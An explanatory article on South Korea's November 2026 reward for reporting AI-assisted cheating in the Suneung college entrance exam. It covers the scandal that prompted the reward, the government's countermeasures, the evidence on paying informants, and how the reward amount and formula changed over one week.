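# South Korea's 100 million won reward for reporting AI cheating in the 2026 college entrance exam

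## The exam and the cheating scandal that preceded the order

On 17 November 2026 the president of South Korea, Lee Jae Myung, told officials to prepare a reward of at least 100 million won (about $75,000) for people who report high-tech cheating in the national college entrance exam, then two days away. Within a week the Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission, the state body that takes whistleblower reports and pays rewards for them, had created a scheme to carry out the order. The exam is officially called the College Scholastic Ability Test (CSAT), but Koreans call it the Suneung.

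### The Suneung

South Korea holds the Suneung, its college entrance exam, every November and labels it by the following academic year, so the exam of 19 November 2026 was the one for 2027. Han wrote on the eve of the exam, in *Korea's college entrance exam captures global interest again* (2026), that hundreds of thousands of candidates would sit it. A year earlier there were about 550,000 candidates at 1,310 test sites, according to *The Decisive Day* (Financial News, 2025). Candidates had to be in their rooms by 8:10 a.m. They took Korean, mathematics, English, and then Korean history together with social studies, science or vocational subjects. Some stayed for a second foreign language or classical Chinese, but for most the day ended at 5:45 p.m.

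The questions are mostly multiple-choice, and in several subjects grades depend on how candidates do relative to one another, so a high score gained by cheating pushes honest candidates down. Jung (2026) reported in *AI cheating puts Korea's decades-old exam system under scrutiny* that the National Education Commission has proposed considering absolute grading and written answers, though educators told Jung that written answers would not keep AI out.

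University places depend on the exam. The Korea Times' *Lee reiterates $75,000 reward for reporting cheating on CSAT* (2026) describes it as the culmination of years of study, in a country where university admission can weigh heavily on career prospects. Candidates who do badly must wait a year to retake it.

Lee called the Suneung "a symbol of fairness and a ladder of opportunity in our society", as translated in The Korea Times' *Lee calls exam cheating 'grave crime,' proposes 100 million won reward* (2026). He also quoted a saying that people can bear poverty but not unfairness, according to 김 (2026), in *[속보] 李, AI 부정에 "처벌 수위 지금까지와 차원이 달라…반드시 잡는다*. A good score can get someone from a poor household into a university that employers respect, but it has that value only while other people believe the candidate earned it. This picture is open to dispute, since families who pay for private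 tutoring have an advantage, but it explains why a scandal in a different exam so quickly became a matter for the president.

### The confession

That other exam licenses certified tax accountants. Its 2026 edition had two rounds, in April and July, and the top scorer disclosed his marks in a press interview. He had missed one question out of 160 in the first round. According to *난 욕심 안 부리고 9급 합격, 좋긴 하더라"…너도 나도 AI 부정행위 자백?* (김, 2026), he scored 100 on the introductory tax law paper, where the average candidate scored 30.18, and averaged 82.875 in the written second round, where 49.75 was enough to pass. People on internet forums began to say that nobody scores like that.

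The Human Resources Development Service of Korea, the public agency that runs the exam, said on 13 November that it had found nothing irregular in its records of how the exam went or in the marking. Two days later the man confessed on a lawyer's YouTube channel. 이 (2026) reports in *세무사 수석, AI 이용 부정행위 자수⋯감독관 앞에서도 사용했다* that the man admitted using a concealed device to capture the questions in both rounds and a generative AI model to answer them. He said he had done the same in the first round of the certified public accountant exam. He had already sent a written confession to the Seoul police and promised to hand over the remaining devices.

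He sat in the middle of the second row in April and in the middle of the front row in July, with two proctors in the room each time. All four proctors told the agency they had noticed nothing suspicious, even though he was near the front. The second round was a written paper, so the device had worked on more than multiple-choice questions.

All this rested at first on one man's statement, which the police still had to check. On the same day, without waiting for the police, the agency apologised, announced a criminal complaint, moved to cancel his pass and promised to check every other national qualification exam for odd results (김, 2026, *'AI 부정행위' 세무사 수석, 합격 취소 추진⋯공단 "업무방해로 고소*).

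On 11 November, four days before the confession, the Seoul education office was already training staff to recognise smart glasses, which can carry a camera and a display. People had first suspected smart glasses in the tax exam, but the man said he had used something else.

### Suspicion spreads to other exams

Within a day, other people were posting confessions online. One anonymous writer claimed to have cheated with AI in the Suneung for the 2024 academic year and to have entered medical school with that score. Another claimed to have passed a civil service exam with an electronic device and to have lent it to three acquaintances. Nobody has confirmed that either writer is who they claim to be, and such posts are easy to make up. Still, they added to the sense that others had cheated too, and that the tax accountant was caught only because of a suspiciously high score.

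The allegations about the Legal Education Eligibility Test (LEET), the entrance test for law schools, need more care because they concern a person who can no longer answer them. By 16 November, people openly suspected a candidate with a perfect score of cheating. Part of the case against him was a mark on his question paper, which suggested that he had first chosen a wrong answer and then corrected it on a question that about 80 per cent of candidates got right. People in the test-preparation business thought that a scorer of his level would not have hesitated there, according to 김 (2026), in *‘리트 최초 만점자’, AI 부정 의혹 확산되자... “수능 국어 문제풀이 생중계” 예고*. That is thin evidence, since strong candidates sometimes stumble on easy questions. He offered to solve Suneung questions on a live stream to clear his name.

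On 18 November a group of lawyers filed a police complaint against the candidate and asked for a compulsory investigation, according to 최 (2026), in *[속보] 변호사들, 'AI커닝' 의혹 LEET 만점자 고발…"강제수사 필요*. He did not appear at the live session on 19 November, the day of the Suneung, and died that day. Four days later the head of the National Office of Investigation told reporters it was not clear whether he had used a device or colluded with anyone. The police had only suspicions that he had also cheated in an earlier Suneung, according to 박 (2026), in *'리트 만점자' 부정행위 의혹에…경찰 "공범 있다면 강제수사 가능*. They are still investigating, but 유 (2026), in *미궁에 빠진 LEET 만점자 ‘AI 커닝’ 의혹…경찰, 공범 여부 밝힐까*, expects his death to make the truth hard to find.

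By the evening of 19 November, the Justice Ministry was also considering checking five years of bar exam essay answers for signs of generative AI, according to 서울신문's *변호사시험 5년치 논술답안 ‘AI 부정행위’ 조사 검토* (2026).

When the government acted on 16 and 17 November, it had many rumours but only one detailed confession, which was about cheating in exams other than the Suneung. These led some people to ask for the Suneung to be postponed until better safeguards were in place, according to 凤凰网's *李在明：举报高考AI作弊者奖励1亿韩元* (2026), which cites the Korean news agency Yonhap. The government did not change the exam date.

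### The prime minister's measures

Prime Minister Han Seong-sook met the ministries concerned on Monday 16 November, set up a cross-government emergency team and promised to mobilise "all national capabilities" (The Korea Times, *PM vows to mobilize all national capabilities to prevent AI cheating*, 2026). The stated reason was more the spread of suspicion from one exam to the next and public worry about state exams in general than the tax exam itself, according to 안 (2026), in *수능 앞두고 AI 부정행위 범정부 긴급대응팀 구성…韓총리, 종합대책 마련 지시*.

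The measures themselves came the next afternoon, in a televised-style address to the nation from the government complex in Seoul.

On the afternoon of 17 November, Han announced the measures in an address to the nation from the government complex in Seoul. *韓총리 "수능 감독 인력 8400여명 추가 배치⋯스마트안경·소지품 전수검사"(종합)* (안 and 서, 2026) has the fullest list. The government would send about 8,400 extra staff to the 1,312 test sites, or about six per site, in addition to some 75,000 proctors already assigned. About 1,800 would deal only with smart devices, and 6,600 would watch the corridors. The extra staff were to check glasses, look for phones that candidates had not handed in, and watch for unusual radio signals.

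For candidates the day would begin with a search:

- They had to hand in every electronic device, switched off, before the first period, and leave their bags in the corridor. Anyone who kept a device would count as a cheat whether or not he or she had used it.
- They had to put their glasses on the desk for inspection. Proctors would look at the glasses again in every period, this time on the candidate's face.
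- Proctors would put a sticker over each button on a candidate's clothes, in case it hid a camera, and check collars and rolled-up sleeves.
- Proctors would check belongings before the first period and again before the third, with metal detectors for anyone who aroused suspicion.

Two further measures dealt with devices that got past the search. The authorities would shut off Wi-Fi in and around the test sites. Just before the first period, the government would also send a loud emergency alert to phones nationwide to expose any hidden ones, according to 채 (2026), in *정부가 수능 AI부정행위 막겠다며 내놓은 '최강 대책'... 네티즌 상당수도 호응*. The alert reaches only phones that are switched on, but a phone has to be on to fetch answers. It would also sound on everyone else's phones, and on 18 November Han asked the public to put up with the noise, according to 라 (2026), in *국무총리 "수능 부정행위 발견 시 '형사책임'*.

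Han also promised that the search for cheating would continue after the exam. Officials would analyse abnormal scores and obtain telecom records showing when and where a suspect's phone had connected to an AI service. Global technology companies had agreed to help when investigators asked about a suspected offence. The government also planned harsher penalties, including extending the ban on retaking the exam from one year to ten, which required a change in the law.

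### The meeting from Manila

Lee was in the Philippines for a summit of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. That evening he chaired an emergency video meeting from a hotel in Manila with Han, the ministers of science, education and the interior, and his chief of staff. He first told officials to recheck Han's list for gaps, taking into account the criticism it had received, and to make sure it worked in the exam rooms. He also told them to look after the proctors, who now had far more to do, and to check routine matters such as the transport of the question papers.

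Lee then went further than Han on several points. He wanted alerts at unannounced times before and during the exam, not just one before the first period.

Han had the AI companies' agreement to cooperate in suspicious cases, but Lee wanted more. He asked for all records of questions that users had sent to AI services with photographs of the exam papers during exam hours, and for a law requiring companies to supply such records. Under Han's arrangement, investigators need a suspect before they can ask a company for anything, whereas a full set of records could lead them to new suspects. But parliament could hardly pass such a law in two days, so at least at first investigators would depend on the companies' voluntary cooperation. *Lee seeks W100m tip-off rewards, tech firm cooperation to tackle AI cheating* (Lee, 2026), in the Korea Herald, also describes the law as a proposal.

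The president ordered a thorough search for cheating, to be carried out in the weeks after the exam and to cover every candidate's results if necessary. He also ordered a settled policy for later years, because the problem would come back each November. He wanted all of this widely known, arguing that cheats who use advanced devices leave data the state can trace, and that telling people so would deter some of them. Perhaps it would, although the tax accountant's marks and confession had exposed him without any data trail. Lee addressed would-be cheats on the social network X that night: "Do not ruin your life by needlessly gambling on a stroke of luck."

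Lee's instructions also included finding a way to reduce the punishment of cheats who report others involved, 김 (2026) later reported in *李 "수능 부정행위 포상금 '최소 1억'⋯가담자 수만큼 가산*. His post on X listed the reward alongside the extra alerts and the AI companies' records. It would be at least 100 million won for each confirmed case, and more where more people had cheated.

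## Why the government chose to pay informants

The reward relied on people who already knew about the cheating and might report it for money, unlike Lee's other measures, which used proctors, phone alerts and company records.

### The reasons officials gave

On 17 November, Lee said only that he wanted to encourage reports, according to the text of his post in 손 (2026), *수능 부정행위 신고 포상금 1건당 최소 1억 원*. Two days later, just after the exam ended, the government said it would keep looking for cheats who had escaped detection in the exam room and wanted the reward to bring in tips about them, as 이데일리 reported in *수능 끝나도 부정행위 추적* (2026).

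On 23 November, the Commission said that cheating with AI smart glasses, tiny cameras and generative AI had created an unprecedented situation, and that cheats were stealing the life's work of hundreds of thousands of candidates (이, 2026, *수능 부정행위 신고 포상금 최대 5억*). It said a drastically larger reward would encourage people to report cheating and so protect the fairness and credibility of the Suneung. Its chair, Jeong Il-yeon, promised to pay informants enough and to protect them to the end.

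The Commission's word "unprecedented" is only partly right. Proctors had caught someone wearing smart glasses at a TOEIC English test in May, and others at university essay exams on 3 and 10 October. *안경 쓰고 AI로 답 찾는다* (이아영, 2026) reports that the Education Ministry knew of four more cases in middle and high schools. By 15 October, the institute that runs the Suneung had added smart glasses to its list of banned items, according to *'스마트 안경' 착용시 수능 무효* (박정민, 2026). The new element in November was a cheat who had come top of a national exam without arousing the proctors' suspicion, which is a better argument for paying informants than the novelty of the devices. The Commission's statement is also weak evidence of how the president reached his decision, because the Commission was explaining it after he had made it.

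Lee added a moral argument on 21 November, when he called exam cheating as serious a crime as corruption by officials. The comparison makes the sum look less unusual, because Korean authorities already offered rewards of this size for reports of corruption in education. Ju reports in *Busan Metropolitan Office of Education to Award 100 Million KRW* that councillors in Busan raised the maximum there to 100 million won after looking at Seoul, which offered up to 200 million, and Gyeonggi Province, which offered up to 300 million. But those schemes paid people to report adults who abused a public position, and many Suneung candidates are still at school. Lee's argument also does not show that paying informants would uncover cheating.

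Lee's remaining reason was deterrence. At the Manila meeting he wanted would-be cheats to know both that they would be caught and how they would be punished. Besides the ten-year ban, he listed expulsion for cheats already at a university and criminal punishment without exception, according to 지미영 (2026), in *이 대통령, 수능 부정행위 신고자에 '1억원' 이상 포상 검토 지시*. His warning on X not to gamble on luck fits the same argument, since a reward can make would-be cheats think they are more likely to be caught.

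### What proctors miss and other people know

Smart glasses look much like ordinary ones. Some of the school pupils whom teachers caught in 2026 had kept touching their glasses, and others had swapped an ordinary pair for a smart pair during the test. *수능 AI 부정행위자, 이렇게 커닝했다* (박아름, 2026) describes a man in his twenties who drew attention at the Suneung itself. He copied numbers onto his mathematics answer sheet without any working, reached for the frame of his glasses and went to the toilet twice. After the paper he pulled up his hood, slumped over the desk and pushed something into his pocket. When the proctor asked for his glasses, he calmly handed over an ordinary pair.

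All these people were noticed because they behaved oddly. A calmer cheat might have got through, as the tax accountant did. 최운호, a former information security chief at the UN refugee agency, objects in *진화하는 AI 안경* (2026) that nearly all the government's measures depend on people finding devices and on punishment afterwards, while the devices become smaller and more ordinary every year. He would prefer rules that require the devices to authenticate themselves. The reward does not answer that objection, since it also relies on finding cheats and does not stop a device from working. But it encourages reports from people who had a much better view than the proctor.

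People who know a candidate can notice signs of cheating that a proctor would miss. A proctor sees the candidate for a few hours and has to spot a device, but the preparation starts much earlier. Someone has to choose and buy the device, learn to use it and practise reading answers discreetly. A brother may see the parcel, a friend may hear a boast, and a tutor who has marked a student's mock exams all year will notice an implausible score. Some of these people can also provide evidence a proctor rarely has, such as an order confirmation or a chat log.

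Sellers are the most interesting potential informants, since one seller may know of many buyers. On 18 November the Prime Minister's Office promised to investigate both buyers and the businesses that sell them devices knowing they mean to cheat, according to *정부, 내일 즉시 수능 부정행위 제보 '1억 포상금' 적용 추진* (김다운, 2026). These sellers and their customers now have reason to fear that the other will report them. This doesn't apply when someone buys smart glasses from an ordinary shop whose staff don't know what they are for.

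Korean law already assumes that officials need information from outsiders. *2023년 「공익신고자 보호법」 조문별 해설서* (2023), a commentary on the Public Interest Whistleblower Protection Act, quotes a Seoul High Court ruling in which the court explained that the act exists because agencies were finding it increasingly hard to detect violations through their own investigations. The court was discussing protection for people who report. The case for also paying them is that people who know about cheating don't necessarily report it. A friend who hears a student boast about cheating loses a friendship by reporting it and gains almost nothing, unless he is competing for the same university place. A reward of 100 million won changes that for a friend or an acquaintance, but probably not for a parent.

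### A worked example of deterrence

The numbers in this example are invented, only to show a pattern. Suppose a candidate would give up two years of life for the university place that cheating would bring, and counts each year of a ban as one year lost. If the chance of being caught is p and the ban lasts b years, the expected gain from cheating is 2 × (1 − p) − b × p years.

The table compares the old one-year ban with the ten years that the government wanted.

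| Chance of being caught | Gain with a one-year ban | Gain with a ten-year ban |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +1.85 years | +1.40 years |
| 20% | +1.40 years | −0.40 years |

At a 5 per cent chance of being caught, cheating is worth the risk even with a ten-year ban. At 20 per cent, it is still worth the risk if the ban is one year, but not if it is ten. With a ten-year ban, cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of being caught reaches about 17 per cent. The reward and the harsher penalty therefore deter cheating only in combination, at least for a candidate who calculates this way.

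If proctors catch 5 per cent of cheats, informants could raise the total to about 20 per cent. This would happen if half of the cheats whom proctors miss have told or shown someone, two in five of those people report it, and officials confirm four in five of the reports. Informants would then expose 16 per cent of the cheats whom proctors missed, or about 15 per cent of all cheats. These fractions are guesses, and the reward acts mainly on the second, the willingness to report.

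Criminological research gives some support to the emphasis on detection. Daniel Nagin's review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) concludes that the certainty of being caught deters crime more reliably than the severity of the punishment. Deterrence depends on how likely would-be offenders think they are to be caught, which is why Lee cared so much about publicity. But he posted only on the night of 17 November, two days before the exam. Anyone planning to use a device had probably bought it by then, though they could still leave it at home. The reward also extends the risk of being caught beyond exam day, because a friend who falls out with a cheat in December could still report him.

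### From phone rings to a single device

The Suneung's best-known cheating scandal, in November 2004, involved many people who could have reported it. In the south-western city of Gwangju, candidates who were strong in a subject smuggled in phones and tapped out their answers as signals. Helpers outside the exam room worked out the answers from these signals and texted them to other candidates, some of whom had paid. Police then searched phone companies' records for suspicious messages and found more groups elsewhere. The authorities voided the scores of about 300 candidates.

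A scheme like that needs many people, and any of them could report it. If 30 people know and each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 79 per cent. This assumes they decide independently, which friends don't. In 2004, people posted warnings online before the exam with no reward on offer, and officials still failed to stop the cheating. Inaction was a bigger problem that year than lack of information, and a reward helps only with the second.

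Generative AI makes most of those people unnecessary. The ring needed strong students to solve the questions, which software can now do. *AI가 만점 받는 시험평가 방식 전면개편해야* (박종진, 2026) reports that researchers at Chungnam National University ran language models on the mathematics section of the Suneung for the 2026 academic year and found that AI available a year ago could already get full marks. No one has to relay the answers either. The tax accountant hid a tiny camera and read the AI model's answers on a phone, according to *AI 안경과 수능* (뉴스웨이, 2026). *18분 만에 수능 96점?* (손유나, 2026), a history of Korean exam cheating since the Joseon dynasty, also says that one AI device is now enough.

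The main weakness in the case for the reward is that a cheat may not have told anybody. In the worked example, suppose only one cheat in ten has told somebody, instead of half. The chance of being caught falls from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent, well under the 17 per cent at which cheating stops being worthwhile. A reward would then work better against groups than against the lone cheat with a camera, who was the reason for offering it.

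It is hard to know how often such cheats act alone. One of the anonymous confessions from mid-November mentioned a device lent to three acquaintances. If that is true (nobody has confirmed it), three people could have informed on a cheat who needed no accomplices. People also like to talk about what they have got away with. Still, the frauds the Commission usually targets involve more people. When it called for reports of research-grant fraud in 2025, offering up to 3 billion won, it described the fraud as organised and planned, with project members often conspiring, according to UNIST's *2025년 「연구개발비 부정수급 집중신고기간」 운영* (2025). Inflating a payroll with fake researchers takes several people and leaves paperwork.

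### Lee's other rewards

Lee had been arguing for large rewards all year. At a Cabinet meeting on 24 February, the head of the Fair Trade Commission, the competition regulator, told him that the market was full of old irregularities. Lee replied that companies knew the regulator had far too few staff to investigate, and that they must be made to believe they would all be caught. He called for rewards big enough to change an informant's life. For reporting collusion worth 400 billion won, he suggested tens of billions of won, so that people would think of hunting for collusion instead of buying lottery tickets. He said even 10 to 20 per cent of the amount would be fine, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee: "Offer Rewards of Even Tens of Billions of Won"*.

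In November he applied the same reasoning to an exam: officials cannot look everywhere, wrongdoers know that, and a startling sum makes everyone around them a possible witness. By then much of the government had taken it up. The Asia Business Daily's *At President Lee's Call to "Give Enough to Shock"* lists the changes:

- In February the Financial Services Commission announced the end of its cap on rewards for reporting stock manipulation and accounting fraud. The limit for unfair trading had been 3 billion won. Informants could now get up to 30 per cent of the unfair gains and fines.
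- In March the budget ministry promised up to 30 per cent of recovered money, with no upper limit, to people who report false claims for subsidies.
- In May ministries announced rewards for reporting hoarding and breaches of price ceilings.
- The government planned a special fund to pay informants, because some people feared that very large rewards would empty ministries' budgets.

The Commission awarded 2 billion won (about $1.3 million) to a whistleblower in a redevelopment case. Lee shared the news on X on 3 June, the day of the local elections, and promised 20 to 30 per cent of recovered money to anyone who reports corruption by an individual, a company or the government (Seo, 2026, *Lee urges voters to the polls*).

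Most of these schemes involve money to recover or a fine to share, and an exam has neither. Sharing the money can suit the state well. In one earlier round, the Commission paid 1.65 billion won to 15 whistleblowers whose reports brought in 31.76 billion, according to Moon's *The Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission Awards 1.65 Billion KRW in Compensation*. The informants got about 5 per cent and the state kept the rest. Paying a percentage also means that a bigger fraud brings a bigger reward, without anyone having to decide what the report was worth.

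Voiding an exam score frees a place for another candidate but recovers no money, so the public bears the full cost of the reward. A reward set at 20 per cent of the money recovered would be zero, so the government had to choose a figure. It could have chosen a small one. The state procurement agency paid between 100,000 and 5.2 million won a person for tips about unfair practices, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Public Procurement Service to Award a Total of 13 Million KRW*. Lee's minimum of 100 million won for a single exam cheat is about 19 times the top of that range. He based the size on his general view that a reward should make people gasp, and no official has published an estimate of what catching a cheat is worth.

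### Research on paying informants

Most of the field evidence comes from the United States and concerns company fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the cases in health care, against 14 per cent in other industries. Rewards are more widely available in health care because the government pays many of the bills, and US law lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. The industries differ in other ways too, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

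In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, Jetson Leder-Luis (2023) studied the same law by comparing what Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, spent on particular treatments before and after whistleblowers sued over them. Cases that settled for $1.9 billion led to savings of nearly $19 billion, mostly because other providers stopped overbilling. This is the most encouraging result for Lee's purposes, because deterrence saved far more than the settlements recovered.

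The effect was smaller for securities fraud. In 2010 the US Congress created a programme that pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalty in larger cases. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, compared companies that the programme newly exposed to paid whistleblowers with companies already exposed under state laws. Accounting fraud became 12 to 22 per cent less likely in the newly exposed group.

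The general finding that people with inside knowledge respond to money probably applies to exams, but the effect sizes don't. Company fraud goes on for years, several employees see the books, and the firms have lawyers who read new legislation and warn the board. A candidate of 18 or 19 cheats on one day, perhaps alone. However, a corporate whistleblower often gives up a career, and much of the reward makes up for that. An acquaintance who reports a candidate usually risks less, so a smaller sum might be enough.

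Another worry is that people who would have reported out of a sense of fairness may hold back if a reward makes them look greedy. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) tested this in the laboratory. Participants could report a wrongdoer in their own group whose cheating harmed outsiders, and the experimenters varied whether reporting earned money and whether other people could express approval or disapproval. Rewards clearly increased reporting and did little to weaken the wish for approval. Participants who faced public judgment reported more when the public understood the harm, and less when it did not.

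Koreans understood the harm of exam cheating very well in November 2026, so based on the laboratory evidence, an informant could expect some approval as well as the money. But the laboratory participants were strangers, so the evidence may not apply to someone reporting a relative.

In *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel give a reason not to offer a small reward. They presented more than 2,000 employees with hypothetical cases of misconduct and varied the legal incentives for reporting it. Money mattered most when people did not find the misconduct especially offensive. When they did, a low reward could be less effective than none, because it put a price on something they would have done anyway. Suneung cheating offends most Koreans, which suggests that many people who don't know the cheater would report it without a reward, and that the money matters mainly to people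 with a reason to keep quiet. However, the study used a questionnaire, and people tend to be more willing to report misconduct in hypothetical cases than in real ones.

### Korea's earlier bounties

South Korea has a long history of paying citizens to report one another for minor offences. The closest precedent for the exam reward dates from 2009, when the Education Ministry began paying people to report violations by cram schools, the private academies where many pupils study in the evening. People could report an academy that had no licence, charged more than the permitted fee or taught past the local curfew. Payments ranged from a few hundred thousand won to about 2 million won.

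The money brought in reports, but it also attracted professional informants. Koreans called them "hakparazzi", from the words for academy and paparazzi, and some made a living from the rewards. In *Help Wanted: Busybodies With Cameras* (New York Times, 2011), Choe Sang-Hun described the wider trade, which included private schools that taught people how to film offenders and claim the bounties.

It is doubtful that any of this reduced cram schooling. Hoon Choi and Álvaro Choi found in *Regulating Private Tutoring Consumption in Korea* (2016) that enforcing the curfews did not significantly cut the time or money families spent on tutoring. They did not study the bounties separately, but the government used bounties to help enforce the curfews. Parents still wanted the lessons and had other ways to buy them.

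Exam cheats are much harder for professional reward hunters to catch than cram schools that stay open late. A hunter can see from the street that a cram school's lights are on at eleven at night, and could collect several such cases in a week, but can't see a camera hidden behind a button. To earn the 100 million won, a stranger would have to get to know cheats or pose as a customer of their suppliers, and either would take time and might lead to nothing. That should limit the number of hunters, but the reward is at least 50 times what most of them could earn from a cram school, so one success would make up for a long wait.

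## How the amount was set and how it is calculated

Officials described the reward in five ways between 17 and 23 November. They always gave the figure of 100 million won, but called it a minimum at first, a maximum the next day and a minimum again by the end of the week.

| Date | Announced by | Amount in won | Paid for each | More money for more cheaters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 November | Lee, on X | 100 million or more | case of cheating | Yes |
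| 18 November | Prime Minister's Office | Up to 100 million | reported matter that proves to be cheating | Not mentioned |
| 19 November | The Commission | Up to 100 million | report | Not mentioned |
| 21 November | Lee, on X | At least 100 million | act of cheating | Yes, "in principle" |
| 23 November | The Commission | 100 million to 500 million | case | Yes, 100 million per cheater |

### From a minimum to a maximum

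In his post of 17 November, which 손 quotes, Lee said he had told officials to add a reward to their plans after the Manila meeting. People who reported entrance-exam cheating with advanced equipment were to receive 100 million won or more for each case. A note in brackets added that the amount would rise with the number of people involved. The Korea Times included the condition that officials had to confirm the case. 지미영 described the order more cautiously, as an instruction to look into paying at least 100 million won.

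Lee's post did not entitle anyone who phoned in a tip that night to 100 million won. A president can tell ministries what to prepare, but Lee had not said which body would pay or what proof it would require.

The next day the Prime Minister's Office issued a press release with a lower offer of up to 100 million won, to be paid if cheating reported to the cheating report centre or through a similar channel was confirmed. According to 김다운, the office promised to write the rules quickly and to try to apply them to the following day's exam. This too was a plan, and the office acknowledged that the rules did not exist yet. Unlike the ten-year ban, the reward apparently needed no vote in parliament, presumably because officials thought existing law allowed one.

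On 19 November, the day of the exam, the Commission announced its own terms. It intended to pay up to 100 million won per report once the authorities had imposed an administrative disposition on the cheater, meaning an official decision such as a voided score. This announcement carried more weight because the Commission would pay the reward. But 100 million won was only a maximum, so the Commission could have paid 1 million won for a report and still met its terms.

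The government had also dropped the supplement for extra cheaters. Under the terms of 18 and 19 November, someone who exposed a group of seven could get no more than someone who exposed one person. If the reward was meant to deter cheating on 19 November, the government had weakened it just before the exam, although most people had probably noticed only the figure of 100 million won.

### Why the ministries announced a ceiling

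Neither the Prime Minister's Office nor the Commission explained the 100 million won ceiling in the statements that 손 and 김다운 quote. The law probably did not require a ceiling that low. According to 이데일리, these rewards are capped at 500 million won by the enforcement decree of the Public Interest Whistleblower Protection Act, which sets out the government's detailed rules under the act. Amending a decree normally takes weeks, so the higher limit was almost certainly already in force on 18 November.

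The change from "or more" to "up to" may have come from habit or from a misreading, though both explanations are guesses. Korean agencies usually advertise a reward by its maximum, as the education offices in Busan, Seoul and Gyeonggi did. The misreading could have happened if someone in the government overlooked the words "or more" in Lee's order. 김다운's article of 18 November left them out, giving the reward as 100 million won per case, and an official who made the same mistake could easily have added "up to".

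There is also a reasonable argument for a maximum, whether or not anyone made it at the time. A maximum lets the Commission pay a lot for a complete chat log and little for a vague suspicion that happens to be right, while a minimum of 100 million won gives both informants at least that much. The minimum is better for attracting reports because people know in advance the least they would receive, but it makes the weakest successful tips very expensive.

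### Lee's correction and the Commission's final terms

On 21 November Lee linked on X to a news article that gave the reward as up to 100 million won, and contradicted it. He wrote that the reward was at least 100 million won for each act of cheating and would in principle rise with the number of cheaters. The article had repeated his own government's announcement, so he was in fact correcting the ministries. His office relayed the post to the press the next day, according to *李 “수능 부정 신고 포상, 1건당 최소 1억…행위자 수만큼 가산* (이, 2026).

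Lee wrote on X as if the scheme already worked this way, but a post cannot change the rules for spending public money. It did put political pressure on the Commission, which could hardly keep the ceiling after the president had publicly rejected it.

Two days later the Commission dropped it and said it would "actively" pay at least 100 million won per case and at most 500 million (about $375,000), adding 100 million for each further cheater caught through the report, as 이 reported for the news agency Yonhap. This came closest to a binding commitment, because the body paying the reward had now named both an amount and a method. But the Commission called it a policy, and a committee must still vote on every payment (김, 2026, *친구랑 짜고 2억씩 나누자"... 수능 포상금 5억에 SNS 뒤집혔다*).

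The decree sets the maximum reward, but the minimum seems to rest only on the Commission's announcement, which the Commission could revise. However, Korean administrative law protects people who reasonably relied on what an agency told them, so an informant who received less than the promised minimum might have grounds for a challenge.

### The formula

The reward is 100 million won times the number of cheaters caught through the report, up to 500 million. If n is that number, then:

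reward = the smaller of n × 100 million won and 500 million won

Lee's wording has the same multiplication without the cap.

| Cheaters caught | Commission's terms of 23 November | Lee's wording of 21 November | Commission's terms of 19 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 million | 100 million | Up to 100 million |
| 3 | 300 million | 300 million | Up to 100 million |
| 7 | 500 million | 700 million | Up to 100 million |

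President Lee's wording and the Commission's calculation give the same reward for reporting one or three cheaters. For seven, the Commission's calculation gives 200 million won less, because the sixth and seventh cheaters do not increase the reward.

The announced minimum of 100 million won seems to include the payment for the first cheater. If it were a base amount, with another 100 million added for each cheater, even a report exposing only one would earn 200 million, and nobody could receive the minimum. 이, who covered the announcement for the news site Insight, also describes the increase as proportional to the number caught, which is inconsistent with a fixed base.

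The reward may not depend only on the number of cheaters, however. 이데일리 reports that the Commission's committee is also supposed to weigh the resulting penalties and the effect on society. A report about one person who sold answers to a whole town might therefore earn more than 100 million won, even if officials punished nobody else. The Commission has not explained how these criteria fit with a fixed sum per cheater. The most natural interpretation is that the formula gives the normal amount and the committee can award more in unusual cases, but the committee has not yet had to decide such a case.

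The phrase "up to 500 million" has misled some people. One online comment that Kim collected joked about cheating with a friend next year and taking 250 million won each. Even if the reward were paid, which is doubtful, and both friends counted as cheaters, the total would be 200 million won, or 100 million each.

The cap matters most for informants who can report many cheaters. A seller with 30 customers in the exam could earn 3 billion won under Lee's wording, but only 500 million won under the Commission's terms, or less than 17 million won per customer. The seller would still have good reason to come forward, but little reason to search old orders for a sixth name, even though the police would like him to.

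The government could raise the limit without parliament, because it issues enforcement decrees itself. The Financial Services Commission (FSC, 2026) chose this method to remove its own caps, amending the decrees under the capital markets act and the external audit act. It argued that fixed limits did not pay informants enough for the risks they took. That argument is weaker for most exam informants, but it would apply to a seller who might face prosecution.

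### What "per case" leaves open

Lee and the Commission both used the Korean counting word *geon*, which can mean a case, an incident or an item. Lee used it both times to count instances of cheating. The Commission used it on 19 November to count reports, and on 23 November it promised money "per *geon*" without specifying what it was counting.

The difference affects how the cap applies. Suppose a seller reports seven customers who have never met. If each customer is a separate case, no case reaches the cap, and the seller gets 100 million won for each, or 700 million in total. If the whole report is one case, the cap limits the reward to 500 million. In Yonhap's English account of Lee's post, which The Korea Times carried on 21 November, the cases are separate, and the total could exceed 100 million won if someone reported several at once. In Yonhap's Korean account of the Commission's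 terms, the reward depends on the number of cheaters caught through a report. The two methods give the same result for up to five cheaters, which may be why nobody has had to choose between them.

Counting acts instead of people would also change the reward for reporting someone who cheated in two different years. The informant might receive 200 million won for the two acts or 100 million for the one cheater.

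The seller could split the report, naming four customers in November and the other three in December. If the 500 million won limit applies to each report separately, the seller could collect 400 million won for the first and 300 million for the second, or 700 million in total. The Commission could prevent this by adding together everything one informant reports, but its announcement did not mention doing so. Even then, the seller could have a friend report three of the names.

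If three classmates report the same cheater, a reward per report could cost the state 300 million won for one voided score. A reward per cheater would cost 100 million won, which the classmates would have to share or which would go to whoever reported first. The formula fits the lower figure better because it multiplies by the number of cheaters, not the number of informants.

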